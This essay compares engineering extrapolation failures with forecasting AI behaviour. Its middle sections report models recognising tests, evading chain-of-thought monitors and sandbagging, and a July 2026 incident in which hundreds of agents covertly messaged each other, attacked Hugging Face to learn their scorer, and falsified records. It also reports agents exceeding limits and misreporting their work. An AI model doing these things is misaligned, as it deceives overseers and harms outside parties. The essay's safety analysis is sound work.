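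Joe Carlsmith separates the issues more carefully in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). A critical try is frightening only when failure is both irreversible and reasonably probable. Drinking from a bottle of water is in a sense a critical try, because someone who drank a deadly poison could not learn from the mistake, but nobody worries about it because poison is so unlikely.

Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, as they did with the Moon landing, by working first in lower-stakes settings that are similar enough to the real one. In another example, physicists investigated in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it could not. Nielsen is glad that physicists made their mistake about the lithium-7 reaction and not about the nitrogen.

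The reply is that both successes relied on well-understood physics. Yudkowsky compares today's AI researchers to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but could not predict what a new one would do. He says good engineers succeed partly because they refuse problems they don't understand. Even an aerospace engineer who plans missions as carefully as NASA does would turn down a request for a contagious virus that reverses ageing.

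Carlsmith agrees that the real worry is whether low-stakes tests of AI can be similar enough to high-stakes situations, particularly if the AI works against the tests. He also doubts that there has to be a single critical attempt. He defines the dangerous point as when AI could disempower all humans if it tried, and distinguishes three cases in which one AI could do this alone, a group of AIs would have to coordinate, or the members of a group would all have to seek power at around the same time. One AI may never be able to do it alone if people and other systems stay strong enough to stop it. Preventing the other two cases looks harder to him, because people may rely on some powerful AI systems to restrain the rest.

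The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Both think that experiments help and that a final failure could be permanent. They disagree about how much of what people learn from weaker systems will carry over to stronger ones, and, as one commenter complains, Yudkowsky's historical examples can't settle that question.

### Is the cause the same?

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that an analogy between two cases is evidence only if a causal relation links the features of the first case and there is reason to think the same relation holds in the second. The philosopher Paul Bartha later added that the person making the analogy should state this relation explicitly and check that no important difference prevents it from holding in the second case.

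The table applies this standard to the three ways in which an extrapolation can fail.

| Kind of failure | Engineering example | Proposed counterpart in AI | Is the causal relation shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small term grows | Heat production grows with volume, cooling with surface | A rare bad tendency becomes common in more capable models | Unknown, because no law gives the rate |
| A threshold is crossed | Above a critical wind speed, a twisting deck gains energy from the wind | An AI turns on its developers once it expects to win | No, because the AI changes its behaviour by anticipating the result |
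| A missing process begins to matter | T2's mixture had never reached the temperature of the second reaction | An AI has never had a real chance to seize power | Yes, but only as a fact about testing |

In the third row, the same thing goes wrong for the same reason, which is that a test can't reveal an effect it doesn't trigger. This holds for any system, so the engineering cases aren't needed to prove it. They are evidence that competent people forget it, even when a great deal is at stake. They aren't evidence that a particular AI method will fail, because the physics that caused the engineering failures has no counterpart in an AI model.

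Some differences make AI the harder case. Engineers could describe flutter and runaway reactions with equations and calculate where the danger began. Nobody has such equations for an AI model's aims, or even an agreed control parameter. It might be the computation used in training, the length of the tasks a model can complete, the access its users give it or the number of copies running. Carlsmith's dangerous point depends on how powerful AI systems are compared with everyone who might oppose them. This is a ratio, like the Reynolds number, and people can change it by altering the power of either side, but nobody knows how to measure it.

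A model may also respond to being tested, whereas the Tacoma deck's motion did not depend on whether Farquharson was watching. An AI that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Repeating the test would then only produce the same reassuring result.

Other differences make the problem easier for AI developers. They can test the finished model itself before release, so they avoid the problem that a small model ship can't in practice match both the Froude and Reynolds numbers of the full-size ship. The test conditions are still artificial, as they are for a real aircraft in a wind tunnel. Developers can also copy the model as many times as they like and test each copy differently, whereas engineers can test a bridge to collapse only once. If a new version behaves badly, developers can usually go back to the old one.

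*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, relies on these advantages. Researchers could isolate single copies of a model, slow them down, and place them in settings that appear unmonitored. They could also examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception, though current methods are crude. The essay estimates that careful iteration has about an 11% chance of success, based on rough guesses about deception, conceptual confusion and sudden jumps in ability, but it rejects Wentworth's certainty that the approach must fail.

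Wentworth answered that training can select only for what a model outputs. A model that learns to report that it has searched its own mind for bad intentions may have learned only to write such reports. More generally, he thinks that people who measure something easy in place of something hard usually misunderstand how the two are connected, so the result may not even move their beliefs in the right direction.

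The engineering record suggests that this claim is too sweeping. The T2 investigators learned about the full-size reactor from tiny samples because they knew what the samples had to match. Lockheed's engineers had good measurements of wings but did not see what they implied for the tail. An indirect measurement is useful when someone knows how it relates to what they want to learn, and researchers still have only a rudimentary understanding of how such measurements relate to an AI model's aims.

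## What successive AI models have shown

Developers can reliably estimate at least one property of a large language model, its *loss*, from much smaller training runs, but they have no comparable rule for how the model will behave. A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text, and its loss measures its average error at this task.

### What carries over from small models

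*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the most widely used formula for predicting loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022:

loss = *e* + *a* / *N*^*α* + *b* / *D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers fit the constants to the results of small training runs. The constant *e* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became. If *α* is 0.3, a plausible value, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the second term. Researchers call such formulas *scaling laws*. Like extrapolation for turbulent flow in a rough pipe, they work because the small runs are already in the same regime as the large one.

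Another rule helps developers choose settings for a large training run, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Normally the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider, so a rate that suits a small network can ruin a large one. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how to rescale each layer's starting values and learning rate so that a training step changes the layer's output by about the same amount at any width. In a common set-up, this means dividing the inner layers' learning rate by 32 when the network becomes 32 times wider. Developers can find good settings on a small network and carry them over to a large one. The method is close to similarity in the engineering sense, but it covers only the training process.

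Neither rule is much use for predicting how a model will behave. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it hardly changes if a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. Two models with the same loss can also answer the same request differently. The scaling laws describe only the first stage of training. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding it for completing tasks, and this second stage shapes much of the behaviour users see.

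Even scores on ordinary tasks are hard to predict. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple curve when researchers control the training closely, but in realistic conditions it frequently departs from that curve because measurements are noisy and developers use different methods.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

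In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities, such as reasoning in several steps, were *emergent*, meaning that models performed no better than chance up to some size and then did much better. The size at which this happened seemed impossible to predict.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers scored the answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their point that all-or-nothing scores jump while smoother measures of the same models improve steadily. For example, if a ten-token answer counts only when every token is right, steady gains in accuracy per token can produce a sharp rise in the score.

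| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Someone who looks only at the right-hand column sees almost nothing and then a rapid rise. The rise is still real for a user who needs the whole answer, because a computer program with one wrong token may not run at all. By Schaeffer's argument, emergence is a case of a small term growing, which people can detect early if they measure the right thing.

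The debate over emergent abilities was still unresolved in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* still presents them as among the most interesting effects of scale, while also noting the objection, and *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* calls reliable prediction of task performance an open challenge. Once an ability has appeared, researchers can easily find a measure that improves smoothly because they know which task to break into steps, but a developer worried about an unfamiliar danger has to choose the measure beforehand.

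### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

A model may receive a thousand requests in a safety test and billions a day after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate what the small test will miss.

An ordinary test records whether the model's answer to each request was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour on any one attempt. A request that the model usually refuses may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of requests rises. If *p* is the highest probability one would expect among *n* requests, then roughly

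−log *p* = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that they fitted to the ten riskiest requests in the small test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. The left-hand side has halved, and it should halve again with each further tenfold increase. The forecast is then about 3% for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and 18% for the riskiest of 100,000, although the small test would probably have produced no harmful answer at all.

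In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 requests for instructions on how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the requests gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

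The forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so if 72% were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by an average factor of several thousand. In most of these larger misses, the predicted and actual probabilities must both have been tiny, because the average difference was less than two percentage points.

The researchers also tested for misaligned choices. They gave a model 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as instructions to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad option were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the small test had made the model favour the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. A model's answers to such questions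 may also differ from how it behaves in real work.

This is good evidence that developers can extrapolate from a small test to heavy use of the same model. But the method assumes that the later requests are of the same kind as those in the test, and Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They also acknowledge that people may use models in new settings as the models' abilities grow. The method can therefore show how a known risk grows with use, but not whether the next model will behave differently.

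### Models that recognise a test

Test results are a poor basis for forecasting a model's behaviour if the model behaves differently because it has recognised the test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, or how often a model recognises that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. A model that seldom recognises tests early in training may therefore do so much more often later.

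It is less clear whether evaluation awareness grows predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters and argued that it does. But the main analysis left out the Qwen models, which showed an anomalous pattern that the researchers linked to earlier reports of test material in Qwen's training data.

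*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) included Qwen among 11 models from three families and found no such law. It measured how well a simple classifier could tell tests from ordinary requests using a model's internal activity. In two of the families, this signal either rose and fell as size increased or was weaker in larger models. Two checks found no sign that the models had memorised the tests, which weakens the reason for leaving Qwen out. The signal also didn't match how the models behaved, so a model's internal activity can distinguish tests from ordinary requests without a corresponding change in its behaviour.

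How models detect tests may also change with scale. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) found that smaller models relied on the format of the prompt, whereas larger ones often reasoned about the situation. A developer could therefore hide a test from a small model by cleaning up the format, but that would not be enough for a larger one. When Singh and Chaudhary combined cleaner prompts with changes to the models' internal activity, the models' behaviour changed in about 71% of 200 cases, more than with either method alone. One would expect a new regime to change the dominant cue in this way. However, all six models tested were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the pattern may not continue.

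OpenAI has reported something similar in its own, much larger models. Its *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next. It adds that evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for its successor, which is very close to the engineering argument's conclusion.

The same article describes a study involving models that often reason about how someone is grading or training them, which OpenAI calls *metagaming*. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in tests, although one might expect the opposite. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The tests therefore no longer reliably showed how often a model misbehaves, but they could still help to rank models, much as a hydraulic model can reproduce the flow accurately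 but not the mixing of air and water.

Evaluation awareness looks like a known weakness that is growing. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, a safety report on two models, on 17 November 2026. The blogger TheZvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. Engineers knew when a wind tunnel had choked, but evaluators cannot tell from a good score alone whether a model recognised the test.

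### Written reasoning that reveals less

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers call this text the *chain of thought*, and they use other AI models to search it for signs of misbehaviour. *Monitorability* is how well these searches detect misbehaviour. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought. This was reassuring because such models can't easily keep a plan out of the text.

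That finding did not hold for long. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to write down incriminating information. Forkast, a trade news site, puts the control scores at 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, describes monitorability as "significantly lower" for most output lengths.

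Most of OpenAI's evidence comes from tests in which researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors. The model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it, and it sometimes evaded them during assigned sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI infers that evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning, since a model would have to write down the steps of a harder task.

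These results show what Astra can do when told to, rather than what it tends to do. By OpenAI's measures, Astra was better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for the more serious misbehaviour. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less of its reasoning.

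People had foreseen this weakness. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, signed a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". So in one sense a known problem got worse, though quickly.

Astra may also differ from earlier models in a more basic way. Forkast, a trade site, reports that it uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model repeat internal computation before it writes anything. This is weak evidence, and OpenAI's overview doesn't mention the technique. If Forkast is right, some of the reasoning that earlier models wrote down may now happen where a text monitor can't read it. That would be a missing process in the sense of the first section. As with the welded hulls of the Liberty ships, the cause would be a new method of construction more than size.

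The trend continued in November, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitors in some tests. Outsiders may soon be able to check how serious this is. TheZvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One, Apollo Research, will examine whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert its safeguards.

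### Twelve hundred agents in July 2026

An *agent* is a model that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data.

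Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days on OpenAI's premises studying the incident for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities and risks, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

The attack seems mainly to have been an attempt to cheat. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They quickly worked out how to produce the right answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack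 did not improve their scores.

Single agents had already shown some of this behaviour. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, drawing on METR's work, reports that agents cheated in 16% of their successful runs on the hardest tasks. One agent designed an attack that would erase itself afterwards, and another faked a screenshot as proof that it had finished its work.

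The table compares the earlier record with what happened in July.

| Behaviour | Before the July tests | In July |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on the score | Common in single agents | Hundreds of agents spent days looking for general ways to cheat |
| Hiding evidence | A few cases | Agents built tools to alter their own records, and about 7% of the records examined contained small falsified parts |
| Unauthorised messages | Present in OpenAI's training runs from May | More than 1,000 agents exchanged messages |
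| Taking on other agents' goals | Invisible in a test of one isolated agent | Some agents gave up their own tasks to gather information for the group |

The last row is the strongest reason to call this a new regime. A test of one isolated agent can't reveal how agents influence each other, just as a test of a wing alone could not reveal the P-38's dive. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even over a very long run. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined it.

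A rough calculation shows why the number of agents matters. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way to leave messages, a test of 100 agents would reveal this only 1% of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents succeeds is 86%. The method of Jones and colleagues can handle this first discovery, but it assumes that each output is independent of the others. This stopped being true once agents could read each other's messages. One agent's discovery was then available to all, and each new member made the board more useful to the next, so the process amplified itself.

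The number of connected agents is a better candidate for the control parameter than model size, which doesn't explain the change. OpenAI describes the unreleased model behind most of the activity as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and agents running on Sol also took part. The amount of reasoning each agent did before it stopped also mattered, since OpenAI found that agents tried riskier strategies as they reasoned more.

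But the incident was also plainly a case of misconfiguration. OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than it uses for released products, and the agents shared a system that let them reach each other and the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. With proper isolation, the agents could not have formed a group or attacked anyone.

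OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and gaining forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. In early July the security team rebuilt the affected system, which happened to wipe the message board. Testing then resumed even though the team's leaders did not understand what the agents had been doing.

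OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. Careful monitoring of training could therefore have detected both behaviours increasing, but it might not have shown what would happen when they were combined.

METR came close to predicting the general problem. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined AI systems inside four companies to assess whether agents could begin operating without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale but could not make such an operation robust, and it expected this to change considerably in the coming months. Even so, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she was wrong about when she began, including how many agents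 were involved and how willing they were to make sacrifices for the group.

Cotra compares the attack with the typical cheating of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. By that measure, she feels the attack was more than halfway to an AI takeover. That personal judgment depends heavily on what the remaining half would require. One reader doubted that most ways of taking over would be available within months, and another thought the agents might just have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. Cotra is more convincing on a narrower point, that these agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so a future group that did try to hide might give no such clear warning.

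Several factors therefore contributed to the July attack. Misconfiguration made it possible, and familiar habits of cheating gave the agents a reason for it. The third factor, interaction between agents, was the one that earlier single-agent tests could not have measured. OpenAI has since begun to test for it, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on unintended communication between agents.

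### Problems that developers caught before release

OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own safety tests. The model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes went ahead without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and did not always disclose what it had done.

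This doesn't suggest a new regime, since agents had exceeded their instructions and misreported their work before, and OpenAI already had tests for both. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", its term for stopping before a difficult task is finished, but a model that persists despite obstacles may also override deliberate limits.

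The case shows that an improving trend can reverse from one model to the next. GPT-6 Astra had stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol in tests, so a developer extrapolating from those two models would have expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve again. OpenAI found the reversal because it tested the new model instead of relying on the old one's results.

A September incident involved a different OpenAI model and was closer to misconfiguration. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that on 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to be offline, got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The isolation failed, as it had in the summer, but people responded much faster. After the alert of 27 June,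 it took more than three weeks to discover what the agents had done to Hugging Face.

OpenAI did release GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, but it had some of the same problems as GPT-6.1. It and its sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI also found them easier to trick into answering forbidden requests, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

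On the other hand, known weaknesses don't always grow. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, measured how often models exploit flaws in a scoring system instead of doing the task. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* gives these results:

| Model | Developer | Rate of exploiting the scoring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
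| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The same kind of cheating had driven the July attack, and within months OpenAI had a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the lowest cheating rate of any that Gray Swan tested. Cheating rates also differ enormously among models from the same period, so a developer's training methods probably matter a lot, and more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. But Gray Swan used only 25 scenarios, and OpenAI saw more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra, so its cheating rate in real work could be different.

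## How engineers enter a new regime, and what AI developers can copy

AI developers can test each new model afresh, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, to check whether earlier results still hold. Engineers have more deliberate methods for going beyond what they have already tried, some of which they developed in response to the failures described earlier. AI developers already use a version of each method, but often without the knowledge that makes it reliable in engineering.

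### Matching the ratio that matters

Bridge engineers test a new deck with a *section model*, a rigid copy of a short length of the deck, mounted on springs in a wind tunnel. They don't need to copy the whole bridge, because flutter depends mainly on the shape of the deck's cross-section and on the ratio

wind speed × period ÷ deck width

The threshold for the Tacoma deck was a ratio of about 4. A 1:50 model would be about 9 inches wide. If its springs let it twist four times a second, it would reach that ratio in a wind of 8.5 miles an hour. The full-size deck, twisting once every five seconds, would reach it at 21 miles an hour. The wind that destroyed the bridge corresponds to about 17 miles an hour in the tunnel. Engineers raise the wind speed gradually, nudge the model at each speed and record whether the twisting grows or fades.

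The model must also have the right damping and the right weight relative to the surrounding air. Its Reynolds number would be about 125 times too small. Engineers usually accept this error because air breaks away from the sharp edges of a blunt deck over a wide range of speeds. They also accept that a section model has no cables or stays, although Tacoma's stays probably delayed its twisting.

Aircraft engineers knew they had to match the Mach number to test models near the speed of sound, but their wind tunnels choked before reaching it. Solid tunnel walls squeeze the air around a model and speed it up, whereas a jet of air with no walls spreads out and slows down. Partly open walls can make these two errors roughly cancel.

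Corneliussen's *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture* reports that engineers had suspected this for years. Just after the war, Ray Wright, a physicist at the NACA's Langley laboratory, used the theory of subsonic airflow to calculate where to cut lengthwise slots in the tunnel walls. When Langley's engineers tried the slots in a small pilot tunnel in 1947, they found, apparently by luck, that the tunnel also ran smoothly slightly above the speed of sound. They then converted two large tunnels, including the 8-foot one that had been used to test the P-38.

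This method works only if engineers know which number governs the effect they are worried about. OpenAI has suggested one for AI. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, for industry-wide capability thresholds based on *perplexity* combined with other evaluations. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed a threshold.

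Perplexity is another way to express a model's loss:

perplexity = *e*^(loss)

A model with a loss of 2 has a perplexity of about 7.4, which means its next-token predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 1.9, the perplexity falls to about 6.7.

Like loss, perplexity is predictable from small training runs. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories would struggle to compare their perplexity values, and that the metric doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them.

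Measuring perplexity would also not have revealed the most important change in the July attack on Hugging Face, because a thousand connected copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy working alone.

Bloomfield and Rushby, specialists in the safety of critical systems such as aircraft controls, say in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that AI evaluators need theories that allow extrapolation "from coverage and reduced models to deployed ones". Bridge engineers have such a theory in similarity, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for how an AI model behaves.

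### Small steps and a rule for stopping

In late August 1947 Chuck Yeager made his first powered flight in the rocket-driven X-1 and reached about Mach 0.85, where the wind tunnel data ran out. He went slightly faster on later flights, and at about Mach 0.94 he found that the elevator had almost no effect. The designers had made the whole horizontal tail adjustable as a precaution, and the team checked that Yeager could raise and lower the nose with it before he went any faster.

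On 14 October, Yeager still increased his speed in stages. Anderson describes how he shut down two of the engine's four chambers as he entered the unexplored range and carefully tested the controls at Mach 0.95. He then relit one chamber and accelerated to Mach 1.06 without the violent shaking that some engineers had feared. The X-1 was also easier to slow down than a P-38 in a dive. If something went wrong, Yeager could cut the engine and drag would slow the plane, whereas gravity kept accelerating the P-38.

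Test teams look for flutter in a similar way. At each speed they shake the aircraft, for example with a sharp tap on the controls or a small vibrating device, and measure how quickly the motion dies away. The table gives invented results for one pattern of vibration.

| Airspeed (knots) | Share of the motion lost in each cycle |
|---|---|
| 300 | 20% |
| 350 | 17% |
| 400 | 13% |
| 450 | 8% |

A pilot would notice nothing wrong at 450 knots. But a straight line through the last two results reaches zero at 530 knots, and because the decline is getting steeper, the real threshold is probably closer to 515. A cautious team would stop and look for the cause, while one that went straight from 400 knots to 550 would already be past the threshold.

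Flutter testing depends on a warning sign that appears early enough, steps small enough to catch it, and a way to turn back. Some kinds of flutter begin so abruptly that damping measurements give little warning. The team must also shake the aircraft in every pattern that could become dangerous, because the damping of one pattern may not predict the behavior of another. At the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, the damping of the deck's vertical waves did not predict its twisting.

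AI developers increasingly work in stages too, as optimists about AI safety recommend. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by the company's own employees, and release to the public. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. In August 2026, OpenAI also did smaller runs of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and examined the models' behaviour while keeping its largest planned run on hold.

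A case from July shows the benefit. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees with limited access to a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions before restoring limited access.

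OpenAI has also adopted a stop rule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a possible problem. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and should pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

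The important part is that work stops after an unexplained alarm, whereas it continued after the one on 27 June. But a written rule doesn't guarantee a quick response. In the September incident, OpenAI still took more than two hours to stop the run.

AI developers lack a measurement like damping, which falls as an aircraft approaches flutter, so they can't tell how much further they can safely go. They can count incidents, but that is like counting the flights on which flutter had already begun. Research on evaluation awareness and monitorability may eventually supply better warning signs.

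How developers respond to surprises also matters. In *Separating the Real from the Imagined*, a history of flight research, Gorn (2000) distinguishes flight testing, which checks whether an aircraft meets its contract, from flight research, which tries to understand the underlying science. Hugh Dryden, who had measured airfoils at high speed in the 1920s, said in 1956 that research flights should reveal "the overlooked and the unexpected problems". Gorn adds that researchers insisted on understanding surprises as well as correcting them. Most pre-release AI evaluations are closer to flight testing.

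Stopping is also expensive, and a developer that stops may fall behind one that doesn't. InfoCom reports OpenAI's complaint that pausing training hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. The company's proposal for shared thresholds would help, but it doesn't specify who would enforce them.

### Making the failure happen

Each of the five F-1 engines that lifted the Saturn V Moon rocket burned kerosene and liquid oxygen to produce about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. In early versions, a pressure wave sometimes formed and circled the combustion chamber hundreds of times a second, which could wreck the engine in moments. The burning released extra heat where the pressure was already high, which strengthened the wave, much as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge drew energy from the wind as it twisted.

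Most firings went well, which made the problem hard to rule out. If an engine goes unstable in 1% of firings, a team that fires it 100 times still has a 37% chance of seeing no instability. The Saturn V used 65 of these engines over 13 flights. At that rate, there would have been a 48% chance of at least one going unstable.

An ordinary successful firing showed only that nothing had set off the instability that time, so engineers tested whether the engine could recover by setting off small explosive charges inside the chamber during firings and timing how long the disturbance took to die away. They altered the injector, which sprays in the fuel and oxygen, and the baffles that divide its face, until the engine recovered in about a tenth of a second. The programme is usually credited with about 2,000 full-size firings, though not all of them involved charges.

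Chemists provoke failures on a smaller scale. A *reaction calorimeter* is a small stirred vessel that measures the heat a reaction gives off as it proceeds, and so reveals how much heat is still to come. If cooling fails, the highest temperature that the intended reaction can reach is

working temperature + unreacted share × adiabatic temperature rise

Suppose a process runs at 80°C and has an adiabatic rise of 150°C. If workers add an ingredient slowly, so that no more than 20% of it is unreacted in the vessel at any time, the worst case is 110°C. If they add it all at the start, the worst case is 230°C. This is why Morton's change from gradual to all-at-once addition was dangerous.

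To find out what happens at the higher temperature, the chemists then warm a few grams of the mixture in small steps, waiting at each one to see if it starts to heat itself. If a second reaction begins at 160°C, the slow process would stay 50 degrees below that even after a cooling failure, but the fast one would reach it. A *pilot plant*, an intermediate-size version of the process, can't replace this test. It can reveal problems with mixing or cooling, but it usually runs at normal operating temperatures, so a successful pilot run at T2 would probably not have revealed the second reaction.

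This approach requires a failure that people can trigger without unacceptable harm and that has the same cause as the failure they fear. AI developers have a close counterpart in tests of *containment*, which means keeping a model inside the systems it is allowed to use. OpenAI has its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape their restricted environments and contact agents they should be isolated from. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company recommends doing this with partly trained versions of new models, after a safety analysis, and fixing any gaps the tests reveal. A breach is easy to recognise, and closing a gap stops any model from using it again.

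Provoking failures is less useful for testing a model's aims. Developers search for requests or situations that make a model misbehave, which they call *red-teaming*. But Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests deliver "very low confidence", because nobody understands the model's workings well enough to know what a passed test implies about other situations. They also criticize relying on further training of the same model to fix the problems the tests find, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse.

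An F-1 baffle that calms the wave from an explosive charge also calms one that starts naturally, because the physics is the same. By contrast, training a model until it passes a test may make it behave better everywhere, or may only teach it to recognise the test. Under OpenAI's guidelines, which take account of this risk, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and block progress if the rate exceeds a set level. Automated graders should also not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to evade the monitors.

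### Margin in the right quantity

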